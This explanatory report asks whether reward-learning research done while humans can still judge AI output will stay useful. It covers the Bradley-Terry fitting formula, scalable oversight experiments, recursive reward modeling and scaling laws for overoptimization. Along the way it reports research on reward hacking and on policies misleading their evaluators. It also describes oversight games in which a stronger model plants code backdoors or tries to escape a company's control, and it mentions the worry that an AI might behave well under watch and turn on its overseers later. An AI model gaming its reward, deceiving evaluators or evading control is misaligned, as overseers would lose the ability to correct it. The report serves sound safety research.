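# Whether Reward-Learning Research Done While Humans Can Still Judge AI Will Last

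## What does a reward model learn, and what changes when its evaluators fall behind?

Reward learning trains AI systems toward goals that nobody can write down as a rule. People compare samples of an AI system's output, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which samples they will prefer. Developers then train the AI system to produce output that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became a standard step in building chatbots after OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022. Safety researchers have since put much work into making reward models more accurate, harder to exploit and easier to inspect.

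All of that research depends on people being able to tell good output from bad, and in some places they have already stopped checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and it quotes an OpenAI researcher who now hardly reads raw code. It argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human review well before the output passes beyond what experts can understand.

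People who improve reward models today mostly work with evaluators who can still recognise the better of two answers. Whether their findings will stay useful when evaluators can no longer do this matters to funders and to researchers choosing a project. That depends a good deal on what goes into a reward model.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error against a reward that the environment supplies, such as points in a video game or a win at Go. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a chain of decisions in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the result is the text with that word added. Text generation therefore has every part of ordinary reinforcement learning except a reward from the environment,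 so developers have to construct one from data.

Developers start with a language model that already writes competent text. Researchers call this model the policy once training on rewards begins. For many thousands of prompts, the policy writes two answers and an evaluator picks the better one. The evaluator may be a person, a person with AI help, or another AI system. Developers like comparisons because most people find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to score summaries out of 10 consistently from week to week.

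The next step is to fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. To connect numbers with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(evaluator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Fitting penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the evaluator's actual choice. If the evaluator picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and fitting moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the evaluator picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and fitting moves the scores closer together, with a correction nearly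 three times as large. The size of the correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the evaluator rejected, which is 0.27 when the evaluator picks A and 0.73 when the evaluator picks B. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. It also has no term for which answer is correct. If 73% of evaluators would choose A, the formula fits perfectly when A scores one point higher than the other answer, even if A is wrong.

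Developers then train the policy to write answers that score well, with a brake. For each answer the training signal is

r(answer) − β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

where p_new is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, p_start is the probability that it gave before this training, and β sets the strength of the brake. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy has become twenty times as likely to write costs 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.3 points of reward. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, in units known as nats. The penalty is there because the reward model has only seen comparisons between answers of the kind the starting policy wrote. Further out its scores are guesswork, and a policy under enough pressure will find answers that score high and are bad, a failure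 known as overoptimization.

### Two kinds of error

A reward model can be wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. It can disagree with the evaluator it imitates (fitting error), or the evaluator can be wrong about which output is better (evaluator error). For example, an evaluator makes an evaluator error by preferring a fluent but wrong answer to a medical question over a clumsy but correct one. A reward model that learns to predict this preference has no fitting error, but it will teach the policy to give fluent wrong answers.

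Researchers can measure fitting error using only the labels they already have, by holding some back and checking how often the reward model predicts them. More comparisons, larger models and better training methods reduce fitting error but not evaluator error. Measuring evaluator error requires an independent source of truth, which researchers lose as tasks get harder.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two interact. Say the evaluator picks the better answer with probability a, and the reward model agrees with the evaluator with probability b. Assume that the two sorts of mistake are independent. The reward model can then be right in two ways: the evaluator is right and the model agrees (probability ab), or the evaluator is wrong and the model happens to disagree (probability (1 − a)(1 − b)). The sum rearranges to

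P(reward model is right) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(2b − 1)/2

Improving the fit from b = 0.75 to b = 0.90 would be a strong result for a research programme, and we can compare how much it would help with evaluators of different quality.

| Evaluator right (a) | Reward model right at b = 0.75 | Reward model right at b = 0.90 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 82% | +12 points |
| 0.80 | 65% | 74% | +9 points |
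| 0.55 | 52.5% | 54% | +1.5 points |
| 0.45 | 47.5% | 46% | −1.5 points |

The same technical advance helps eight times as much with a good evaluator as with one who is barely more accurate than chance. If the evaluator's accuracy, a, is below 0.5, the advance does harm because it makes the reward model better at reproducing judgments that are wrong more often than right.

Research on reward models and research on evaluators therefore make each other more valuable. If evaluator quality a is 0.55 and reward-model fit b is 0.75, raising b to 0.90 adds 1.5 points, and raising a to 0.80 adds 12.5. Doing both adds 21.5, which is 7.5 more than the sum of the separate gains. So a sceptic who says that reward-model research is nearly worthless once evaluators fall behind is right if nothing is done to improve the evaluators, but someone who expects oversight research to succeed has reason to want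 good reward models ready when it does.

The numbers are only illustrative, because real errors are often correlated, and the correlation can matter more than the values of a and b. If both values are 0.80 and the errors are independent, the reward model is right 68% of the time. Its accuracy would be 100% if all its disagreements with the evaluator were on comparisons the evaluator got wrong, and 60% if they were all on comparisons the evaluator got right.

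The helpful kind of correlation is common when evaluators are merely careless. Lapses of attention are random, so a reward model fitted to many comparisons averages them out and becomes more accurate than its own labels. But it does learn systematic errors, such as a preference for long, confident answers. Labels from an evaluator who has a 55% chance of being right on each question are therefore much more useful for training than labels from one who is reliably wrong on 45% of questions, though both are equally accurate. The errors that a policy can find and exploit in training are the systematic ones, so those are the ones to worry about, and the formula is a fair guide for them.

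### How far scalable oversight has come

Work on the evaluator's side of the problem is called scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues recount that the term has had two meanings. Dario Amodei and co-authors used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision, and Samuel Bowman and co-authors used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The second meaning is now the usual one; Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term for aligning models smarter than humans. In practice, it covers methods that let a weaker evaluator reliably judge a stronger AI. Examples are AI-written critiques, debates in which two AI systems argue opposite sides, breaking a task into parts, and recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems trained with reward models help people judge the next, more capable system.

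In April 2025 the field still had no agreed way to compare these methods, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) set out to provide one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, tried to measure how oversight holds up as the gap in ability widens. It treated oversight as a contest between a Guard and a stronger opponent, Houdini, and had language models of many sizes play both roles in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them by talking. In Debate, the Guard decides which of two debaters is defending the truth. In Backdoor Code, the Guard audits programs for planted flaws, and in Wargames it tries to stop a role-played AI from escaping a company's control. Each model received an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role in each game.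 The paper plotted these ratings against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers.

They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. In chess, a player with that advantage is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. They let the Guard work up in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, and chose the best number of stages. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a Guard that picks a side at random is right half the time.

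More capable Guards did better in the debates, while more capable debaters gained no advantage, which is encouraging. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger Guards may simply have known more of the answers. This objection is serious because an evaluator who already knows the answer needs no oversight method. The games are also simple, and the Houdinis deceived because they were prompted to.

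Recchia and colleagues tested people on two-option questions from contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. In one experiment, 192 participants got 55% right unaided, almost exactly the accuracy of the near-useless evaluator in the table above. They could then consult an AI model that was right 75% of the time. After questioning it freely, they reached 71%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Reading AI-written arguments for both options did not raise accuracy overall, though it helped when the model was wrong.

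A second experiment gave 106 freelancers more opportunity to check the model's answers. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions, saw the answer of a model that was again right 75% of the time, and spent about twenty minutes per question on web research. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide the checking. The guided group scored 73% and the unguided group 74%. In both groups, confidence in the model's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong, because participants who found nothing that contradicted the model took this as support. A separate group of ten who used web search without AI also scored 73%.

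In an earlier, more hopeful study, Bowman and co-authors found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that on factual questions accuracy was highest where participants had not talked to the model. They think participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That works while people know things the model does not, but it stops working as models improve. They add that their own null results concern simple methods and are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general.

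Dividing the work between humans and AI gave better results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how well each could judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

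The researchers then tried nine forms of AI assistance for the human raters. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters less accurate whenever the verdict was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned about this over-reliance. Showing only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and with this aid the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Under the formula, raising evaluator accuracy from 75.1% to 91.3% increases the value of the same improvement in fit from 7.5 points to 12.4.

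Two details of the study bear on how long such results will remain valid. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters, who were by then more practised, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%, the search results no longer helped, and the fullest form of assistance lowered accuracy. Every percentage above also depends on reference labels from especially careful human raters. The researchers expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, which would make this kind of experiment harder to run when people most want its results.

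Recent results on debate are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025) found that human evaluators judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4 to 10% more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, in experiments designed so that about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while one-sided advice made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The low starting accuracy in the debate condition is an artefact of the design, but debate still moved evaluators from below 50% to above it, and 50% is the point where the formula changes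 sign and better fitting starts to help rather than harm.

When a weaker AI model took the evaluator's place, the results were mixed. Without an induced false belief, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The study paired stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles and added a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the evaluator from approving wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the evaluator at telling right answers from wrong, and the evaluator checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the evaluator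 only summarised them. The study tested only five pairings, and the three that worked were also the most capable.

Those experiments tested single judgments. Training is a harsher test because the policy keeps adapting to the evaluator's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, trained a policy on competition-style mathematics with a weaker AI model as evaluator, and held back the true answers to measure accuracy. With the evaluator alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When the policy also learned to write critiques of its own solutions for the evaluator to read, the evaluator's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with critiques, compared with 72.6% without them and 77.3% when training directly on the true answers, so debate training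 closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The method needed critiques to be capped at 150 words. In trials without a cap, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was correct.

These gains are real, but in every case someone already knew the right answers, since the experiment could not have been scored otherwise. It is less clear that the gains will carry over to open-ended work. Most methods assume that a person can correctly judge each small piece of a divided task, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some pieces will stay hard to judge. For instance, experts disagree about how much a given experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming, and a wrong judgment there can invalidate the conclusion that rests on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, considers it premature to rank the methods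 for AI agents in commercial use. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production. Good evaluators for superhuman work do not exist yet, so planning reward-model research around them means assuming that they will be developed.

### Four ways for research to last

Arguments about whether reward-model research will last often go wrong because the two sides are thinking of different ways it could stay valuable.

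The most demanding way for this research to last is as a component, where a later system contains the reward model, the training procedure or a direct descendant of one of them. This requires later systems to still need a model that stands in for an evaluator too slow or too expensive to consult on every output. That need can disappear, as it did in the experiment of Kenton and colleagues, where an AI evaluator scored the policy's answers directly, with no separate reward model. It can also move to another part of the system. Jain and colleagues note that even developers who rely entirely on AI raters may still use human judgments to train and check those raters.

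A method of measurement is less tied to any particular system. Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the evaluator's verdicts matched the withheld true answers at each stage of training, and found that the match worsened while the reward kept rising. The same procedure works whether the score comes from a person, a reward model or an AI evaluator. It requires tasks with known answers that resemble the tasks without them, and that resemblance gets harder to argue for as the two kinds of task diverge.

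Findings that guide later choices vary a lot in how long they remain useful. In the Google DeepMind study, showing raters the evidence and hiding the verdict was good advice only until the raters had some practice. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the evaluator at telling right from wrong. This condition has a better chance of lasting because it concerns the relation between two abilities rather than a particular model or level of skill, but experiments still need to test whether it does.

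Finally, research leaves behind datasets, software, and people who have seen a policy exploit a reward model and know what to look for. Sun and van der Schaar, for example, offer tools that let researchers without specialised processors test ideas about reward models. These benefits are real but hard to measure. Almost any research programme can produce them, so they are not by themselves a reason to prefer reward-model research to other safety work. They also shrink if AI systems take over the engineering.

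## Why did researchers start with reward learning before oversight was solved?

The people who developed RLHF did not expect unaided human judgment to be good enough for long. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and later led its human-feedback team, had thought since 2015 that simple versions of the method would run into difficulties, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions. He worked on it anyway because of what this report calls the dependency argument: more ambitious oversight methods also learn from an evaluator's judgments, so somebody had to get that part working first.

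In February 2017 Christiano listed three research directions that he thought covered much of the key work. Reliability meant keeping a trained system from behaving terribly in rare or unfamiliar situations. Reward learning meant obtaining a training objective close to what people want. Amplification meant producing a training signal for tasks where AI should do better than people can. In his example, developers could train a system to write city plans that sound good to people, but he saw no way to train one to plan cities better than people do without spending billions of dollars trying out its ideas.

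He briefly connected the second direction to the third, noting that the expert who supplies the feedback might be a person with AI assistance, and eventually might be an AI system aligned with human interests. Reward learning would then be a procedure for turning someone's judgments into a training signal, and developers could swap in a better judge later.

By Christiano's demanding definition, a technique is scalable if it continues to work just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. A reward function that only roughly matches what people want fails this test unless it becomes more sophisticated in parallel, because a sufficiently capable policy will exploit the mismatch. So RLHF with unaided people was not scalable by his definition, though the same procedure with a steadily improving evaluator might be. He also observed that reward learning was already growing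 quickly in popularity, while almost nobody was working on amplification. Anyone deciding in 2017 where one more researcher would help most could have read his list as a case for amplification.

### Recursive reward modeling

The fullest plan for improving the evaluator step by step came from DeepMind, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). It rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Roughly speaking, if the first assumption holds, fitting error can become small, and if the second holds, the evaluator has a chance of keeping up with a policy that can do things the evaluator cannot.

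The recursion starts with ordinary reward modeling, which produces a first agent, A(1). After that, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent A(k). It might summarise a large amount of data, supply relevant facts or solve a sub-problem the user has chosen. The user's assisted judgments then train the reward model for A(k). The scheme requires A(k−1)'s job to be simpler and narrower than A(k)'s.

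Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes fantasy novels. To judge its work directly, a person would have to read each novel in full. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written in December 2022 after he moved to OpenAI, Jan Leike says that training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 50,000 comparisons. If each comparison involved two novels and each novel took ten hours to read, 50,000 comparisons would take a million hours.

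So the user first trains separate assistants to summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can judge whether an assistant has done it well. The user then compares novels using the assistants' reports, and those comparisons train the novelist's reward model.

Suppose the plot summariser tends to miss contradictions between early and late chapters. The user will not penalise them, and nothing in training will discourage the novelist from writing them. Leike and colleagues recognise the general problem and say that the parts of the evaluation must together cover everything, because the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the proposal leaves out.

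They also use an analogy from logic to explain why the recursion might greatly extend what users can evaluate. In plain reward modeling, the policy looks for an output x that the user will approve, which has the form "there exists an x such that φ(x)", where φ is the user's check. Adding an assistant that finds the worst weakness y in a plan x changes the form to "there exists an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)". The user still checks only one plan and one weakness, but the claim covers every weakness. More rounds of assistance add more alternations of "there exists" and "for every", and such statements can express nearly anything that mathematicians care about. The analogy holds only if the assistant finds the worst weakness, which is the hard part in practice, as the experiments of Elasky and colleagues with critics of varying ability suggest.

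### Do errors accumulate?

The 2018 paper leaves open whether mistakes by a narrow agent lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train, or whether the process can correct itself. A simple model shows how much hangs on this. Let each stage pass on the previous stage's verdicts with a fraction e of them flipped at random. After k stages, the chance that a verdict still matches the original is

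1/2 + (1 − 2e)^k / 2

If e is 5%, the match is 86% after three stages and 67% after ten. One remedy Leike and colleagues mention is an ensemble, a group of agents doing the same job. If three assistants vote at every stage and their errors are independent, the match after ten stages is 93%, but voting doesn't help if all three make the same mistakes.

Real recursion is safer than this model in that the user takes part at every stage and may catch an error, but riskier in that training pushes a policy toward whatever errors earn reward. Recent evidence on independence is discouraging. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how a policy and an evaluator can adapt to the same errors when a system judges itself, and reports that such errors can carry over to judges from different model families. The errors can build up until the evaluator labels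 every output correct. The survey concludes that recursive self-evaluation needs evidence independent of both the policy and the evaluator. In the 2018 plan, that evidence comes from the user, whose share of the evaluation work shrinks with every stage.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested an approach similar to the novel-writing example by training a GPT-3 model to summarise whole novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. People judging a higher-level summary read the summaries it was based on instead of the book. Having them read the entire book first would have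 cost more than fifty times as much per judgment.

The resulting summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of human-written summaries, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. Each round of training also changed the lower-level summaries, so the model's input was unfamiliar when it summarised them, and this problem got worse at higher levels. Wu and colleagues generally found that more training on the lowest level improved the ratings of summaries one level up, although they did not measure the effect systematically. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that improvements can carry up the levels as well as mistakes.

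The trial divides the task itself, whereas the 2018 plan, recursive reward modeling, divides only the evaluation. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prefers to describe the whole problem as supervising AI on hard tasks, but tasks can be hard for different reasons. Judging a summary of a novel is hard because the novel is long, and anyone with enough time can do it. An evaluator may be unable to judge a proof or an experimental design even with unlimited time, and we can learn little about such tasks from success with long books.

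### Five challenges, and where the evaluator went

Leike and colleagues name five challenges that reward modeling would face in scaling to complex tasks, sorted below by the kind of error they involve.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Users cannot afford enough judgments to teach the reward | Fitting |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model meets situations unlike its training data | Fitting |
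| Reward hacking | The policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, or tampers with the process that computes the reward | Mostly fitting; tampering is a security problem |
| Unacceptable outcomes | The policy does something too costly to happen even once | Partly fitting: the reward model must recognise dangers that nobody has yet seen the policy cause |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right but the policy fails to pursue it | Neither |

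No row in the table covers an evaluator who examines an output carefully and still reaches the wrong conclusion. The paper then discusses ten approaches to the five challenges, including adversarial training, estimating the reward model's uncertainty, and continuing to collect feedback while the policy trains. Several of these approaches implicitly depend on a competent evaluator. For example, continued feedback counters reward hacking because the user can spot the hack and correct it.

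The paper relies on recursive reward modeling to address the evaluator's limits, and treats the five challenges as the problems that remain when feedback is good. Online, a reader asked about people whose judgment fails in unfamiliar circumstances. A member of the team replied that the problem was obviously important, that DeepMind was thinking about it, and that it was outside the paper's scope. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but someone could make excellent progress on nearly everything in the table without reducing evaluator error.

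The last row matters because some researchers think the hardest problem in alignment is a policy that pursues its own goal despite a correct reward. Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that developers can detect such behaviour and retrain the policy if they have a reward function they can trust in new situations. If he is right, good reward models are useful even against a failure they do not cause. This approach requires developers to update the reward model at least as fast as the situation changes.

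### The retrospective of 2023

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, Christiano explained why he still stood behind his 2017–2020 work on it. He argued that debate and recursive reward modeling use the same technical ingredients as RLHF, above all learning a reward from an expensive overseer. Giving a human overseer three AI assistants makes oversight even more expensive, because assisted judgments take longer.

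He also thought it hard to work productively on advanced problems before anyone has built the basic solution. Before 2017, he says, most machine-learning researchers he talked to dismissed training on expensive human judgments as impractical for mundane reasons, so they took no interest in its deeper flaws. Leike recalls thinking it reasonably likely that the method would not work at all. Once it did, researchers could produce realistic cases of policies that mislead their evaluators, which they could previously only predict. A good deal of older alignment research had also addressed problems that arise only if learning from feedback takes prohibitively many judgments, and the early experiments showed that it does not.

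Christiano's remaining argument was that people who have taken a method from theory into practice are better able to judge which plans are too complicated to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, often dismisses plans on those grounds. Christiano replied that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters, and that most implementation difficulties can be solved through small steps and feedback from experiments.

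Christiano cautioned that improving or studying RLHF is not automatically alignment work, nor necessarily beneficial, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He said the work that most excited him included robustness where failures are rare but very damaging, and training AI to answer correctly where overseers cannot easily judge the results. Critics answered that RLHF had sped up commercial AI, but that alleged harm has no bearing on whether later methods depended on RLHF.

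### How good does the foundation have to be?

The dependency argument has a weaker and a stronger version, which are easy to confuse. In the weaker version, researchers need some working form of reward learning before they can test more ambitious oversight. In the stronger version, further refinement of reward learning has to come first, or at least brings good oversight closer. Working reward learning has existed for years, so a funder considering a reward-modeling proposal in 2026 needs the stronger version.

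The modest claim is well supported, within limits. Wu and colleagues took their training procedure largely from OpenAI's earlier work on summarising short texts with human feedback, and could hardly have run their experiment without it. But some oversight research did not need RLHF. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested iterated amplification, which builds up answers to hard problems from answers to easier sub-problems, on algorithmic tasks with no external reward function. In the same year, *AI safety via debate* (2018) reported a basic experiment in which debaters helped a judge that could see only a few pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. The paper called debate in natural language "proposal only". Reward learning was therefore a prerequisite only for training for oversight on open-ended tasks in ordinary language,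 though that was the most important part of oversight research.

*Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022) states the stronger claim most plainly. OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for aligning artificial general intelligence, but called it a core building block of the scalable proposals it found most exciting, "and so it's valuable to perfect this methodology". That inference is too quick, because RLHF has to be good enough for its role in those proposals, but whether perfecting it helps depends on their other parts. As the table in the previous section showed, even a large improvement in fit adds almost nothing when the evaluator is barely better than chance.

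OpenAI itself acknowledged that most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful if AI development goes through a major discontinuity. It also said that the hardest parts of alignment might have little to do with the training signal, though a good signal would be necessary anyway. Leike's account of why early systems matter also fits the modest claim better. He wrote that problems become tractable once researchers have a basic system that works, "even if just barely at first", and a way to measure whether a change is an improvement. This supports having something to iterate on, but does not establish how long researchers should keep iterating on reward models before turning to evaluators.

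The most telling evidence against the stronger claim is Christiano's own concession in the discussion under his retrospective. He had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up work to RLHF did poorly at the scale of GPT-3 and seems to have begun working only later. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his early work, because researchers could have waited and worked on something else in the meantime. Better reward models would not have removed the delay, which came from the size and ability of the language models.

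Some experiments were also too easy to show what oversight needs. In OpenAI's work on AI-written critiques, the critiques helped already competent evaluators find 50% more flaws on average. But Leike, Wu and Yeh, presenting the work, conceded that the task was not really difficult for people, who could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes.

There is still a case for refinement, because errors accumulate across stages. In the simple model above, reducing the error at each stage from 5% to 1% raises the match after ten stages from 67% to 91%. If oversight turns out to involve many stages of AI systems helping to train their successors, small improvements in fit at each stage would matter far more than they appear to in a single stage. However, no experiment described here has come near ten stages. The sources therefore support the modest claim well, but support the stronger one only for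 refinements that carry over from one stage to the next.

### If the whole approach has a ceiling

A more radical critic will say that none of this matters, because training on evaluators' judgments, even with a perfected form of RLHF, cannot work for systems far more capable than people. On this view, evaluators will miss what the system is doing, however much help they have. Worse, a system that understands its situation could behave well while it is under control, then turn on its overseers when they can no longer stop it.

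Christiano granted that this would be a powerful argument if true, since most of the benefits he claimed would then not be real, but he did not think anyone had shown it to be true. He wrote that almost all the arguments for failure begin to apply only after AI reaches human level, and that it is unclear how far after. He regarded the chance that systems learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures as a completely open empirical question, on which existing arguments might justify a probability of 50% but not 90%. He also thought critics had not ruled out fundamental improvements to RLHF.

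The most important reply, about timing, is that there may be a ceiling but it is not known to be low. Leike also concedes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that recursive reward modeling will not scale indefinitely, but argues that it only has to scale far enough to supervise AI systems that do a large share of alignment research.

Whether it can reach that far depends on whether evaluating research is easier than producing it. Leike's best evidence is an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write, and its four reviews take about twelve hours in total. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, only modestly more than the 62.5% expected if each had accepted papers at random at the conference's rate of roughly a quarter. Committees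 that agree can also both be wrong, because reviewers can miss the same flaws.

Leike acknowledges cases where the assumption fails. Finding a deliberately hidden flaw in code may be harder than rewriting the code from scratch, particularly if running it would be dangerous. An AI system might design a drug by predicting its effects on the body without being able to explain them, and human trials would not reveal side effects that take decades to appear. In such cases, he says, people would have to discard work they cannot verify and accept the loss.

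The case for early reward learning depends on a period in AI development when people can judge the systems' work only with assistance, and the systems are useful enough to help with the next stage. Neither Christiano nor Leike estimates how long that period would last. OpenAI acknowledged that there may be no such period, because the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless properly aligned.

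## Do findings about overoptimization survive a change of evaluator?

Researchers saw policies overoptimize their reward models in early RLHF experiments on language, but for several years nobody measured the effect carefully because human evaluation is expensive. People have to compare the policy's answers at every stage of training, and small differences take many comparisons to detect.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces human evaluators with a large reward model to save money. This substitution also bears on whether such research will last. If an experiment on overoptimization works with a model as the evaluator, at least its method does not depend on people being able to judge the answers.

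### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, started from the reward model that the company had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. It has 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. A policy wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the better one. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against these smaller models and tracked the gold score as they did so. The experiment used no new human labels, although the gold model had been trained on them.

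The researchers optimized in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of this procedure can be calculated as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and the researchers had to measure the KL divergence during training.

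With both methods the small model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the starting policy is

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α governs how quickly quality improves at first, and β governs how quickly overoptimization erodes the improvement. This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the β that set the strength of the brake in the training signal. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

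The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, so lowering β allows more optimization before the gain starts to fall. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats or about 148 samples, and the gain there is 1.0. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.20, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain rises to 1.25.

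| Samples per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, β = 0.25 | Gold gain, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

At ten samples the two reward models are nearly interchangeable. The difference between them grows with stronger optimization, and it is largest for a developer who has gone past the peak without noticing. The reinforcement-learning curve is even more sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β by the same fifth, from 0.40 to 0.32, raises the peak from about 1.8 to 2.7 and moves it from a KL divergence of 20 nats to 70.

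In the experiments, larger reward models had lower β, and the constants changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for a given model. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training but did not overoptimize more, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies. The KL penalty kept the policy nearer its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so stopping early would have given the same result. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

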